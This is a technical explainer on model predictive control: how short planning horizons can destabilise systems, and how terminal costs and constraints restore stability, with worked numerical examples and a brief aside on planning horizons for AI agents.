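# Terminal costs and terminal constraints in model predictive control, and what they suggest for AI planners with short horizons

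## What is model predictive control, and why does it plan only a few steps ahead?

Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of steering a system by repeated planning. At regular intervals, a computer predicts how the system would respond to various sequences of actions, chooses the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, and carries out only the first action. It then measures the system again and makes a new plan. Oil refineries and chemical plants have used MPC since the 1970s, and engineers now also use it in buildings, cars, aircraft and robots.

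Each plan covers a limited number of steps, N, called the horizon. The calculation leaves out whatever happens after step N unless the designer accounts for it, either by penalizing the plan according to the state it ends in (a terminal cost) or by restricting where it may end (a terminal constraint). Control engineers developed both methods because a controller that doesn't account for anything beyond its horizon can make a system unstable.

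### A heated house

In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, Shi and Jones (2026) tested MPC in an occupied home with a heat pump. Such a home has all the parts of the general control problem.

The **state** is the set of numbers that describes everything about the system's present condition that affects its future. For a house, it might consist of the temperatures of the room air, the walls and the floor. The walls and floor matter because they store heat. If two houses both have air at 22 °C, the one with colder walls will cool faster. The **action** is whatever the controller can set, here the output of the heat pump. The **model** is a rule that takes the present state and action and gives the next state. Shi and Jones's model also takes in outdoor temperature and sunlight, so the controller needs a weather forecast. The **stage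 cost** is the cost of a single step, for example the energy the heat pump uses in the next quarter of an hour multiplied by its price at that time. There are also limits, such as the heat pump's maximum output and the room temperature range the occupants may want, for example 21 to 25 °C.

An ordinary thermostat reacts to the present temperature. A controller with a model and a forecast can warm the floor in the early afternoon, when the outdoor air is mild and the heat pump efficient, so that the stored heat keeps the house warm into the evening. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) describes a 31-day trial on two storeys of an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where MPC cut the energy use of the rooftop heating and cooling units by an estimated 40% at similar comfort. David Blum, who presented the trial, added that savings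 depend more on how bad the old control system was than on how well MPC performs. The same caution applies to Shi and Jones's simulations, in which one setting of their controller used 31.9% less energy than the default controller.

### The loop and the optimisation problem

The basic procedure has four steps, which Grüne, in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, sets out in much this form:

1. Measure the present state.
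2. Find the sequence of N actions with the lowest predicted cost from that state.
3. Apply the first action and discard the others.
4. When the next step begins, go back to 1.

The controller computes N actions but uses only the first, then plans again. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that this lets the controller respond to events. If somebody opens a window, the next plan starts from the colder temperature that the sensors measure, not the warmer one that the previous plan predicted. A controller that followed one long plan without taking new measurements could not make this correction.

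Step 2 contains the mathematics. Let x(k) be the predicted state and u(k) the planned action k steps from now, ℓ the stage cost and f the model. The controller chooses u(0), …, u(N−1) to minimise

ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N))

subject to these conditions:

- x(0) is the measured state;
- x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), so that the plan obeys the model;
- every x(k) and u(k) respects the limits on states and actions;
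- x(N) lies in Ω.

The function F is the **terminal cost**, a term that depends on the plan's last state and represents the cost of everything after it. Ω is the **terminal set**, which contains the states where the plan may end, and the last condition is the terminal constraint. To use neither, a designer sets F to zero and lets Ω contain every permitted state.

Gammelli and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without terminal costs or constraints. A car approaches an obstacle at high speed, and its controller plans only a short way ahead. At first every plan ends before the obstacle, so no plan contains a collision and the controller doesn't brake. By the time the obstacle comes within the horizon, the car may be too close to stop, in which case the optimisation problem has no solution. A terminal set containing only states from which the car can still stop would have ruled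 out the earlier plans.

Practical controllers often soften some of the limits. On a very cold night, there may be no permitted action that keeps the room above 21 °C, and a strict limit would leave the controller without a plan. Shi and Jones therefore let the predicted temperature cross its bounds, but with a large penalty.

### Why the plan stops

A house will still need heat next week and next year, so the natural aim is to minimise the sum of all future stage costs, without end. The lowest total that anyone could attain from a state x is its **cost-to-go**, V(x), also known as the value function. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a method that rests on a relation between the cost-to-go of one state and that of the next:

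V(x) = min over u of [ ℓ(x, u) + V(f(x, u)) ]

The equation means that the lowest total cost from the current state is the cost of one step plus the lowest total cost from the state that step leads to, with the action chosen to minimize the sum. It follows from the principle of optimality, which is that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from the point where it begins. A controller that had V exactly could plan a single step ahead and still act optimally, because V already includes the cost of all later steps. The terminal cost F is a substitute for V when V is unavailable.

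Suppose a system's state is a single number x and its next state is x⁺ = 2x + u, so the state doubles at every step if the controller does nothing. Let the stage cost be x² + 10u², which weights u² ten times as heavily as x². Solving Bellman's equation gives V(x) ≈ 31.32x², and the best action is u ≈ −1.516x. Starting from x = 1, the first step costs 23.98 and leads to x ≈ 0.484. The cost-to-go from there is 7.34, and the two add up to 31.32, which matches V(1) as Bellman's equation requires.

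The answer is this simple because the model is linear, the cost is quadratic and the action is unlimited. Suppose u must lie between −1 and 1. The rule u ≈ −1.516x then gives an action outside these limits once x exceeds about 0.66, and from x = 1 or higher no permitted sequence brings the state back to zero. The formula for V holds only near the target. Computing V also gets harder quickly as variables are added. A table of V covering 100 values of each of three temperatures has a million entries, and one for ten temperatures has 10²⁰. *Teaching MPC* (2021) describes the classical methods for computing optimal feedback as limited mostly to linear systems and nonlinear ones with rather few variables.

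Cutting the plan at N steps turns an endless problem into one with N unknown actions, which standard optimisation software can often solve with all the limits included. The software must finish before the next action is due. In a chemical plant it may have minutes, but a robot may need tens or hundreds of solutions a second. A longer horizon makes each of these problems larger.

Prediction error is another reason to plan only a few steps ahead. Forecasts of things like the weather get less accurate the further out they go, and an error in the model affects every later state in the plan. *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports 100-step simulations with horizons of up to 100 and various levels of error. At the highest level of error, a horizon of 20 gave the lowest regret, which is the extra cost over the best a controller could have done with full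 knowledge. In a numerical example in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems* (2024), a horizon of 7 gave the best guaranteed worst-case performance for one size of model error, but the cost the controller actually incurred hardly changed with the horizon.

### From 1963 to the stability theory of 2000

Model predictive control (MPC) was proposed before computers were fast enough for it. A. Propoi described a controller with a moving horizon in 1963, and a 1967 textbook by E. B. Lee and L. Markus sketched the loop of measuring, planning and applying the first portion of the plan. Qin and Badgwell (2003) write in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* that the standard theory of the 1960s, linear quadratic Gaussian control, had an infinite horizon and strong stabilising properties, but generally left out limits on inputs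 and states. This was a serious problem for the process industries, because a plant often earns most when it runs right at its limits. Engineers at Shell Oil began using their own version of MPC in 1973, and Jacques Richalet and colleagues published the first description of applications in 1976. Chemical processes suited the method because they change slowly enough for the computers of the time. MPC could handle the limits, but its finite horizon gave up the stability that came with an infinite one. Theorists spent much of the next two decades working out how to restore it. Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000) gathered the results in *Constrained model predictive control*, which Grüne considers probably the first systematic account of the conditions for stability.

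### Receding horizons and fixed deadlines

"Planning N steps ahead" can mean two things. With a **receding horizon**, the end of the plan moves forward with time, so a plan made at step k runs to step k + N and the next one runs to step k + 1 + N. With a **fixed deadline**, the end stays where it is, so each plan is one step shorter than the last. For a controller that plans once an hour, starting with a four-hour plan at noon, the two develop as follows.

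| Time now | Receding horizon of four hours | Fixed deadline at 16:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | plans to 16:00 | plans to 16:00 |
| 13:00 | plans to 17:00 | plans to 16:00 |
| 14:00 | plans to 18:00 | plans to 16:00 |
| 15:00 | plans to 19:00 | plans to 16:00 |
| 16:00 | plans to 20:00 | stops |

Heating a house calls for a receding horizon because the job has no set end. A fixed deadline suits a job that does end, such as the bioreactor run in *Towards a modeling, optimization and predictive control framework for fed-batch metabolic cybergenetics* (2023). Operators feed a culture of cells until a set final time, and the controller always plans up to that time. The distinction also matters for AI agents, because planning a task that ends on Friday is a different problem from always planning a week ahead.

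With a fixed deadline and a perfect model, a new plan repeats the remainder of the old one, as the principle of optimality requires. With a receding horizon, each new plan extends one step past the end of the previous one, and that step can change what is best now. The controller may therefore abandon its earlier plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

### The closed loop and stability

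The **closed loop** is the system as it actually evolves under repeated replanning. With a receding horizon, its path consists of the first steps of many plans and may not resemble any of them. Designers have to study this path to know how the system will behave, because a sensible-looking plan at each step doesn't guarantee a sensible path.

Designers usually want **stability** first. Grüne defines it for a closed loop with a target state, such as a desired operating point. A system that starts close to the target must stay close, and a system that starts anywhere in some stated region must approach the target over time. In the one-number example, the rule u ≈ −1.516x roughly halves the distance to zero at every step, so that closed loop is stable. With u = 0, the distance doubles at every step, so even the smallest disturbance grows without bound.

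Staying within the limits does not guarantee stability. Gammelli and colleagues point out that an MPC controller can keep every state and action within bounds indefinitely and still fail to bring the system to its target.

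## How can a short horizon make a system unstable?

In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman warned that his colleagues often assumed, "tacitly and incorrectly", that an optimal control law must make a system stable. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017) quote the warning in their standard textbook, *Model Predictive Control*, and give an example in which an optimal controller destabilises a system that was stable without it. "Optimal" means only that the controller minimises a stated cost. When that cost covers N steps, the controller can minimise it exactly and still send the system away from its target.

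Some early users knew that short horizons had limits. Nikolaou, in *Model Predictive Controllers*, recalls that in 1968 Rafal and Stevens controlled a distillation column with a horizon of one step, because computers could not handle a longer one. Rafal and Stevens wrote that such step-by-step control "need not be overall optimal".

### Finite sums and abandoned plans

With a stage cost such as x² + 10u², an infinite horizon gives stability. A sum of infinitely many stage costs can be finite only if the costs shrink towards zero, which happens only if the state approaches the target. So if any path has a finite total cost, the path with the lowest total cost must lead to the target.

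This argument fails over a horizon of N steps, because the sum of N stage costs is finite whatever the state does. The optimal plan may therefore end with the state diverging.

Replanning makes the result harder to predict. The first action of a plan is the best start if the rest of the plan follows. With a receding horizon it usually doesn't, even if the model is perfect, as *Receding Horizon Control* (Keviczky, 2006) points out. *Predictive Control for Linear and Hybrid Systems* (Morari, 2019) plots the planned and actual paths for one system, which separate when the horizon is 5 and match when it is 20. With an infinite horizon they coincide exactly, because each new plan covers the same future as the rest of the old one.

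### The one-number example, horizon by horizon

The system x⁺ = 2x + u with stage cost x² + 10u² is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the controller attaches a weight p to the square of the next state, so that it chooses u to minimise

10u² + p(2x + u)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −2px/(10 + p), and the next state is then

x⁺ = 20x/(10 + p)

Every step therefore multiplies the state by 20/(10 + p). Johansson (2018) explains in *Linear quadratic and model predictive control* that a state multiplied by a constant factor at each step converges to zero if the factor's magnitude is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. The loop here is stable exactly when p is greater than 10.

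The weight p depends on how many steps the controller plans. Let the terminal cost be x², which is what every other state in the plan costs. With N = 1, the next state is also the last one, so p = 1. For longer horizons, p has to include the cost of the later steps as well. Putting the best action back into the expression above gives a lowest cost of 40p/(10 + p) times x², and the present state adds x² of its own. One more step of planning thus turns p into

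1 + 40p/(10 + p)

Rawlings and colleagues call this calculation a backward Riccati iteration. Starting from 1, it gives 4.64, 13.67, 24.10 and 29.27, and it converges to about 31.32, the weight on x² in the exact cost-to-go V(x).

| Horizon N | Weight p on the next state | Factor per step | Total cost over all time, from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.818 | infinite |
| 2 | 4.64 | 1.366 | infinite |
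| 3 | 13.67 | 0.845 | 50.1 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 0.586 | 32.0 |
| 5 | 29.27 | 0.509 | 31.4 |
| ∞ | 31.32 | 0.484 | 31.3 |

The last column follows from the factor. If each step multiplies the state by a, the action is u = −(2 − a)x, and the step costs [1 + 10(2 − a)²]x². The next step costs a² times as much, and so on, so the total is

[1 + 10(2 − a)²]/(1 − a²)

times x². For N = 3 this is 14.34/0.286, or about 50.1. That controller is stable but costs 60% more than the optimum. One more step of planning reduces the excess to about 2%.

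These figures would be the same with no terminal cost and a horizon one step longer. The extra action would affect only a state the plan doesn't count, so the controller would set that action to zero, leaving only the x² cost on the previous state.

A rough comparison shows why a two-step horizon is too short. Starting from x = 1, the action u = −2 brings the state to zero in one step and costs 40. With no action, the state goes to 2, 4 and 8, which costs 4, 16 and 64. Inaction therefore costs 4 over one step, 20 over two and 84 over three, so it costs more than acting only if the controller plans at least three steps ahead. The best action lies between these extremes, but the balance shifts in the same way as the horizon grows. The cost of control comes immediately, while most of the cost of inaction comes later, and a short horizon leaves much of it out.

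The plans themselves look odd, even where the closed loop is stable:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 2, first plan | 1 | 1.366 | 2.484 | – |
| N = 2, actual path | 1 | 1.366 | 1.867 | 2.551 |
| N = 3, first plan | 1 | 0.845 | 1.155 | 2.099 |
| N = 3, actual path | 1 | 0.845 | 0.714 | 0.603 |

With N = 3, the first plan reduces the state once and then lets it grow, because growth beyond the third step adds nothing to the plan's cost. Every later plan has the same shape and ends with the state at more than twice its starting value. The closed loop still converges, because the controller applies only the first action of each plan. That action is the strongest relative to the state, because the most steps of the plan follow it. But the plans are a poor guide to cost, and the first one predicts a total of 24.1, less than half of what the controller eventually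 incurs.

If the job ended after three steps, it would be right to follow the first plan to the end. That plan has a total cost of 24.1, including the cost on the final state, while replanning at each step with a receding horizon gives a total of 32.3, calculated the same way. Rawlings and colleagues therefore say that stability is not a relevant property for a batch process that stops at step N. Nikolaou adds that even a signal that would eventually grow without bound may be harmless in a batch if it grows slowly relative to the length of the run. The trouble comes from using a plan suited to a fixed deadline on a task that continues.

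The number of steps needed for stability depends on the system and the cost function. With an action penalty of 100u² instead of 10u², the same system would still be unstable at N = 4 (a factor of 1.195) but stable at N = 5 (a factor of 0.763). Morari charts this kind of dependence for an unstable system with two state variables, covering action weights up to 1,000 and horizons up to 40.

*Theory in Model Predictive Control*, by Jones and Zeilinger, gives a more realistic example, a simulated Cessna Citation aircraft that starts 10 metres from its intended altitude. Every quarter of a second, the controller adjusts the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. With N = 10, or two and a half seconds of planning, it brings the aircraft back to its intended altitude. With the same weights and elevator limits but N = 4, or one second of planning, the closed loop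 is unstable.

### A stable system that the controller destabilises

The one-number system doubles its state when left alone, so a weak controller merely fails to rescue it. The example of Rawlings and colleagues is more troubling because their system needs no rescuing. Its state consists of a number w and the previous value of w, and it evolves as

w⁺ = (4/3)w − (2/3)w₋ + u

where w₋ is the previous value. With no action, any disturbance dies out in oscillations that shrink by about 18% a step. The quantity that the designer wants to keep at zero is the output

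y = w₋ − (2/3)w

The stage cost is y² plus 0.001 times the sum of the squares of w, w₋ and u. Acting therefore adds almost nothing to the cost, and neither does a large w, as long as y stays small. The terminal cost applies the same weights to the last state.

In a system with several state variables, the **eigenvalues** replace the single factor from the earlier example. Each one is the factor by which one pattern of motion grows or shrinks per step, and the system is stable if all of them are smaller than 1 in size. With N = 5, the larger eigenvalue of the closed loop is 1.307, so the state grows roughly fifteenfold in ten steps. With N = 7 it is 0.989, so the system is barely stable, and as the horizon lengthens it approaches 0.664. The other eigenvalue is about 0.001 in all three cases.

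The instability arises because the next output is w − (2/3)w⁺, which is zero if w⁺ = 1.5w. A controller can therefore hold y at exactly zero by multiplying w by 1.5 at every step. This keeps the heavily penalized quantity on target, but w grows exponentially. Starting from w = 1, the penalty on w² is about 0.06 at the fifth step but exceeds 3 at the tenth. A five-step horizon ends before that penalty becomes large. In control theory, 3/2 is an unstable zero of the system, and a controller that exploits it in this way is said to invert the zero.

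Systems like this one first respond in the wrong direction. If the example system starts at rest and receives a constant action of u = 1, its output goes to −0.67, then −0.56, 0.04 and 0.75, and eventually settles at +1. A steam boiler can do the same, because adding cold water collapses some of the steam bubbles and may lower the water level before raising it. A controller that looks only one or two steps ahead will therefore choose a negative action when it needs to raise the output. That action lowers the output later, and the controller responds with a larger negative action. A controller that plans far enough ahead takes the eventual response into account and chooses a positive action.

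Nikolaou gives a second example of the effect. A push on his process does nothing after one step, lowers the output by one unit after two steps and raises it by two units after three. The controller plans two pushes over a horizon of three steps, so for the second push the plan includes the wrong-way response but not the larger correct one that follows. The closed loop is unstable, and it remains so when Nikolaou raises the penalty on changing the action, which is the usual remedy for a controller that reacts too strongly. A longer horizon might help, and Nikolaou obtains stability by requiring the last planned action to be the one that would hold the output at its target permanently.

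A long horizon does not guarantee stability if a strict limit applies to the near future. Nikolaou reports an example by Zafiriou (1991) in which a controller has to keep a process's output within ±0.3 two steps ahead, but the process initially responds in the wrong direction. A long enough horizon stabilises the process without the limit, but adding the limit makes the closed loop unstable however long the horizon is. As the horizon grows, the largest growth factor approaches 1.45 per step if the controller plans one move, or 2.63 if it plans two separate moves. The instability arises because the controller has to rely on the early, wrong-way response to satisfy the limit in time.

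### Running into a dead end

In the cases so far, the controller always finds a plan. A short horizon can also lead the system to a state from which no plan satisfies the limits. For example, the car in Gammelli and colleagues' textbook ends up moving too fast to stop in time.

Morari demonstrates this with a double integrator, as do Jones and Zeilinger. The system behaves like a trolley on a track, and its state is a position and a velocity. At each step the velocity adds to the position, and the action adds to the velocity. The action must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the position and velocity must each stay between −5 and 5. The horizon is N = 3, and the stage cost is the sum of the squares of position and velocity plus ten times the square of the action. In the run that Jones and Zeilinger show, the third planning problem has no solution.

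A start at position −4 with velocity 3 gives the same outcome, and the arithmetic is easy to follow. The controller brakes as hard as it can from the first step:

| Planning problem | Position and velocity now | Next three positions under full braking |
|---|---|---|
| First | −4 and 3 | −1, 1.5, 3.5 |
| Second | −1 and 2.5 | 1.5, 3.5, 5 |
| Third | 1.5 and 2 | 3.5, 5, 6 |

The first two plans respect every limit, but the third cannot, because even full braking takes the trolley to 6. Morari stresses that this failure needs neither a disturbance nor a modelling error, and this example has neither. In Morari's version of the MPC loop, the controller reports that the problem is infeasible and stops, but a real trolley would keep moving with no valid instruction.

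From its starting state, this trolley could not stop within the permitted track. Stopping from a velocity of 3 takes 3 + 2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 10.5 units of track, and the whole permitted track is only 10 units long. A horizon of five steps would have revealed the problem in the first plan but could not have solved it. Morari accordingly distinguishes two sets of starting states for the double integrator: those from which the controller can make a first plan, and those from which it can keep making plans as the system moves. If the system starts in the first set but outside the second, it eventually reaches a state from which the controller can't make a plan.

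The margin between success and failure can be small. An online lesson, *Recursive feasibility*, simulates a similar system, also with N = 3. The system starts at position −1 with velocity 1, and both must stay between −1 and 1. If the controller can choose actions between −0.3 and 0.3, it finds a plan at every step. If the range is −0.25 to 0.25, it finds no plan at the second step. The lesson also computes the set of all states from which the system can stay within its limits forever. At position −1, the highest velocity in that set is 0.975, so the starting velocity of 1 was slightly too high. The lesson gives a hypothetical example of the same failure in the controller of a car's anti-lock brakes.

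In both of these examples, the system started in a state from which it couldn't recover, and the short horizon only hid this. A short horizon can also lead a controller into such a state. Suppose the actions in the one-number system are limited to between −1 and 1. From x = 0.5, the single action u = −1 would bring the state to zero. A controller with N = 2 chooses u ≈ −0.32 instead, because a stronger action would increase the total cost over those two steps. The state then moves to 0.683, 0.934 and 1.276. Above 1, even the strongest permitted action can't stop the growth, since 2x − 1 is greater than x. The controller reached this point in three steps, each of them optimal over its own horizon.

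Suppose the state must also stay between −5 and 5. The controller still finds valid plans at 1.276 and at the next state, 1.743. The planning problem becomes infeasible only at 2.486, two steps after recovery became impossible.

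## How does a terminal cost restore stability?

The unstable controllers described above let the state grow because their objective ignored growth after step N. A terminal cost F accounts for that growth by penalizing the state in which the plan ends. If F equals the optimal cost of continuing forever from any such state, planning one step ahead is as good as planning over an infinite horizon.

### The exact terminal cost

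Bellman's equation relates V(x(0)) to V(x(1)). Applying it a second time, to V(x(1)), gives

V(x(0)) = min over u(0), u(1) of [ ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + V(x(2)) ]

After N such steps, the right-hand side is the N-step planning problem with V as its terminal cost. Its lowest cost is therefore V(x(0)) for every N, and the optimal plan's first action is the one an infinite-horizon planner would choose. The mismatch between successive plans also disappears, because each new plan continues the last.

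In the one-number example, a one-step controller with the exact terminal cost, 31.32x², chooses the infinite-horizon optimum, u = −1.516x. The state then shrinks to 0.484 times its previous value at each step, whereas with a terminal cost of x² it grows by a factor of 1.818.

The cost-to-go can look quite different from the stage cost. Bitmead, Gevers and Wertz (1990), in *Adaptive Optimal Control The Thinking Man's GPC*, give a deliberately awkward example with two state variables:

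x₁⁺ = 2x₁ + u
x₂⁺ = x₁ + 2x₂

The stage cost is (x₁ + 0.001x₂)² + 0.1u², so it puts a weight of only one millionth on x₂². But x₂ doubles at every step, and the controller can influence it only through x₁. The cost-to-go therefore puts a much larger weight on x₂², 15.3. A controller needs a horizon of about 25 steps to stabilise this system if its terminal cost repeats the state part of the stage cost, but only one step if its terminal cost is the exact cost-to-go.

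Designers seldom know V exactly. When both the terminal cost and the model contain errors, the best horizon is often either one step or as long as possible, according to a bound in *Suboptimality Analysis of Receding-Horizon Quadratic Control With Unknown Linear Systems* (Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter, 2026). However, stability does not require an exact terminal cost.

### The decrease condition

The usual requirement is the **decrease condition**. From every state x in the terminal set, there must be a permitted action u that keeps the next state in the set and satisfies

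F(f(x, u)) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, u)

In other words, some action lowers the terminal cost by at least the stage cost of taking it. The exact cost-to-go meets the condition with equality.

A terminal cost F that meets the condition never underestimates the cost-to-go. Suppose the controller starts at x and keeps taking actions that satisfy the condition. Each action lowers F by at least its stage cost, and F is never negative, so the stage costs sum to at most F(x). The lowest attainable total, V(x), is therefore also at most F(x).

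A designer can construct such an F without knowing V. The designer picks any simple rule that brings the system to its target and sets F(x) to the total cost of following that rule forever from x. This total is ℓ for the first step plus F of the next state, so the condition again holds with equality. The rule is the **terminal controller**, although MPC may never apply it.

In the one-number system, the rule u = −1.2x shrinks the state by a fifth at each step. Following this rule forever gives a total cost of 42.78x², well above the optimum of 31.32x². A controller that plans one step ahead with 42.78x² as its terminal cost has a total cost of 31.85x², so even a mediocre rule can provide a terminal cost good enough for nearly optimal control.

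### The stability proof

Let V_N(x) be the cost of the best N-step plan from x, including its terminal cost. The standard proof compares this cost before and after one step, assuming an accurate model and no disturbances:

1. At x(0), the controller finds the best plan, u(0), …, u(N−1), which leads through x(1) to x(N) and costs V_N(x(0)).
2. It applies u(0) and pays the first stage cost. The system is now at x(1).
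3. One possible plan from x(1) consists of the unused actions u(1), …, u(N−1) followed by one extra action v. Let v be the action that the decrease condition guarantees at x(N).
4. This plan omits the first stage cost of the old one. At its end, it replaces F(x(N)) with ℓ(x(N), v) + F(f(x(N), v)), which by the decrease condition is no larger. It therefore costs at most V_N(x(0)) − ℓ(x(0), u(0)).
5. The controller searches for the best plan from x(1), and the best plan can't cost more than this one.

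The result is

V_N(x(1)) ≤ V_N(x(0)) − ℓ(x(0), u(0))

So the optimal cost falls at every step by at least the stage cost just paid. The following figures are for the one-number system with N = 2, a terminal cost of 40x² and a start at x = 1:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the best plan from x = 1 | 31.70 |
| Stage cost of its first action | 24.56 |
| Difference, the most that the shifted plan can cost | 7.14 |
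| Actual cost of the shifted plan, from x = 0.465 | 6.90 |
| Cost of the best new plan, from x = 0.465 | 6.86 |

With a terminal cost of x², step 4 fails. The two-step plan from x = 1 ends at 2.484, where even the best extra action adds 22.4 to the plan's cost, while dropping the first action removes only 5.0. The optimal cost rises from 13.7 to 25.5 in a single step.

### Why a falling cost brings the state to its target

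A **Lyapunov function** is a function that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. Rawlings and colleagues compare it to the energy of a mechanical system with friction. Friction removes energy until the system comes to rest.

The proof depends on V_N falling by at least the stage cost at each step, because a quantity can fall forever without reaching zero, as the sequence 5, 4.5, 4.25, 4.125 and so on does in approaching 4. V_N starts at a finite value and can't become negative, so its falls add up to at most that value, and the sum of the stage costs is finite too. With an infinite horizon, a finite total cost was enough to bring the state to its target, and the terminal cost makes the same argument work for a planner that looks N steps ahead.

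Stability also requires that a system starting near its target stay near it. In the example above, V_N(x) is 31.70x², which never rises and is always at least x². The state therefore never gets more than √31.70, or about 5.6, times as far from zero as it started. This bound is loose because the state here shrinks at every step, but a similar bound holds for systems whose state moves away before it returns. In general, the proof requires V_N to be small near the target, which follows if F is small there and the terminal set surrounds the target.

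When the terminal cost meets the decrease condition, the total closed-loop cost is at most V_N(x(0)), the predicted cost of the first plan. Grüne states this result, which follows from adding up the inequality over all steps. The three-step controller in the earlier example lacked a suitable terminal cost, and it incurred a cost of 50.1 after predicting 24.1.

Longer horizons reduce the overestimate. With a terminal cost of 40x², the predicted cost from x = 1 falls from 33 at N = 1 to 31.70, 31.41 and 31.34 at N = 2, 3 and 4, approaching the true cost of 31.32. With a terminal cost of x², the predicted cost approaches 31.32 from below.

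### Sufficient but not necessary

In the one-number example, a one-step controller with terminal cost px² is stable for any p above 10. The decrease condition is stricter. The smallest possible sum of the stage cost and the next terminal cost is (1 + 40p/(10 + p))x², and the condition requires this to be no more than px². That simplifies to

p² − 31p − 10 ≥ 0

which holds for positive p from about 31.32 upwards. For this system, the smallest weight that meets the condition is therefore the weight in the exact cost-to-go.

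| Terminal weight p | Factor per step | Cost predicted by the first plan, from x = 1 | Actual cost over all time | Decrease condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.333 | 14.3 | infinite | no |
| 10 | 1.000 | 21.0 | infinite | no |
| 15 | 0.800 | 25.0 | 42.8 | no |
| 20 | 0.667 | 27.7 | 33.8 | no |
| 31.32 | 0.484 | 31.3 | 31.3 | yes |
| 40 | 0.400 | 33.0 | 31.7 | yes |
| 100 | 0.182 | 37.4 | 35.2 | yes |

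For p between 10 and 31.32, the controller is stable even though the condition fails. With p = 20, for example, the optimal cost falls at every step, but by only 82% of the stage cost. The proof doesn't cover this case because it requires a decrease of the full stage cost.

A controller that meets the condition can still have a higher total cost than one that fails it. A terminal weight of 20 fails the condition and gives a cost 8% above the optimum, while a weight of 100 meets it and gives a cost 12% above. A very large terminal weight makes the controller bring the state almost to zero in one step, which takes more control effort than it saves later.

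With several state variables, a heavy terminal cost may not even give stability. Bitmead and colleagues show this with a system whose second variable multiplies by ten at every step:

x₁⁺ = x₁ + u
x₂⁺ = cx₁ + 10x₂

where c is any number other than zero. Suppose a one-step planner has the terminal cost a(x₁² + x₂²). Its action can't affect the next value of x₂, only the next value of x₁, so it moves x₁ towards zero and x₂ grows without bound. This happens however large a is. To restrain x₂, the controller would have to give x₁ a suitable value of the opposite sign to cx₂, and it will do so only if the terminal cost contains a term in the product x₁x₂. The exact cost-to-go has such a term.

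### The fake Riccati equation

In the one-number example, the weight in the exact cost-to-go is the one that a further step of planning leaves unchanged:

p = 1 + 40p/(10 + p)

This is the system's **algebraic Riccati equation**, and the 1 on the right is the weight on x² in the stage cost. At p = 40 the right-hand side is 33, so 40 is not a solution. Replacing the 1 with 8 raises the right-hand side to 40, so 40x² is the exact cost-to-go for a different stage cost, 8x² + 10u².

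An exact terminal cost makes a one-step planner optimal over an infinite horizon. A one-step planner with terminal cost 40x² therefore acts exactly like an infinite-horizon planner with stage cost 8x² + 10u², and both choose u = −1.6x. The one-step planner's own stage cost gives x² a weight of 1 instead of 8, but this doesn't affect its choice because no action can change the present state.

The same rearrangement works for any p. The state weight of the equivalent infinite-horizon planner is

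q = p − 40p/(10 + p)

Marie-Antoinette Poubelle named the rearranged formula the fake algebraic Riccati equation because it treats a weight from a finite-horizon calculation as if it solved an infinite-horizon problem. *Fake algebraic Riccati techniques and stability* (1988), by Poubelle, Bitmead and Gevers, uses the equation to prove stability. In the example, q is at least 1 exactly when p meets the decrease condition, so a planner that meets the condition behaves like an infinite-horizon planner whose stage cost weights the state at least as heavily as the original does.

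For longer horizons, p is the weight that the plan implicitly puts on the next state. With a terminal cost of 40x², the equivalent state weight is 8 for a one-step horizon, 2.30 for two steps and 1.29 for three, and it approaches the true value of 1 as the horizon grows. With a terminal cost of x², the equivalent weight is negative for horizons of up to five steps and 0.61 for six.

Bitmead and colleagues give conditions under which the equivalence guarantees stability. The model must be linear and the costs quadratic, with no limits on states or actions and a positive cost on every action. The equivalent state weight must not be negative, which for several variables means that no state may have a negative cost. The actions must be able to stabilise the system, and any motion that would not die out by itself must add to the equivalent stage cost. In the one-number example, all these conditions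 hold for p above 30. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Bitmead and colleagues give a stable two-variable example in which one of the equivalent weights is −48.

*Finite Receding Horizon Linear Quadratic Control* (Nevistić and Primbs, 1997) develops an analysis that covers arbitrary terminal weights and includes the fake Riccati equation as a special case. For nonlinear systems, *Stability margins of nonlinear receding horizon control via inverse optimality* (Magni and Sepulchre, 1997) uses a counterpart of the equation to show that several receding-horizon controllers are optimal for a modified problem. These controllers therefore share the stability margins of optimal control, which means they tolerate certain errors in the system or its actuators.

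Because of this equivalence, an observer can't always infer a controller's horizon or costs from its behaviour. If the example system follows u = −1.6x, the controller could be planning one step ahead with a heavy terminal cost or over an infinite horizon with a heavier stage cost. But for p between 10 and 30, the state converges while keeping more than half its value at each step, which rules out an infinite-horizon planner with a stage cost of the form qx² + ru² and positive q and r. Even with a tiny q, that planner's optimal rule would leave slightly less than half the state at each step.

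The two planners would also respond differently to advance notice of a disturbance. Suppose the state is zero and both planners learn that a disturbance will add 1 to the state in the step after the coming one. The infinite-horizon planner with stage cost 8x² + 10u² prepares by choosing u = −0.32 now. The one-step planner does nothing yet, because the disturbance lies beyond its horizon.

Bitmead and colleagues conclude that a designer who needs stability might as well use an infinite-horizon controller. This is reasonable for a linear system without limits, because software can solve the Riccati equation directly. But engineers use MPC mainly to handle limits and nonlinear models, which make both the planning problem and the choice of terminal cost harder.

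### Stability without optimal plans

If the model is nonlinear, the planning problem may have many local minima, and the software usually isn't guaranteed to find the best plan before the next action is due. The stability proof still works with a suboptimal plan if it costs no more than the shifted old one, because any such plan gives the required fall in cost. Pierre Scokaert, David Mayne and James Rawlings showed in 1999 that MPC can be stable with suboptimal plans that meet this condition.

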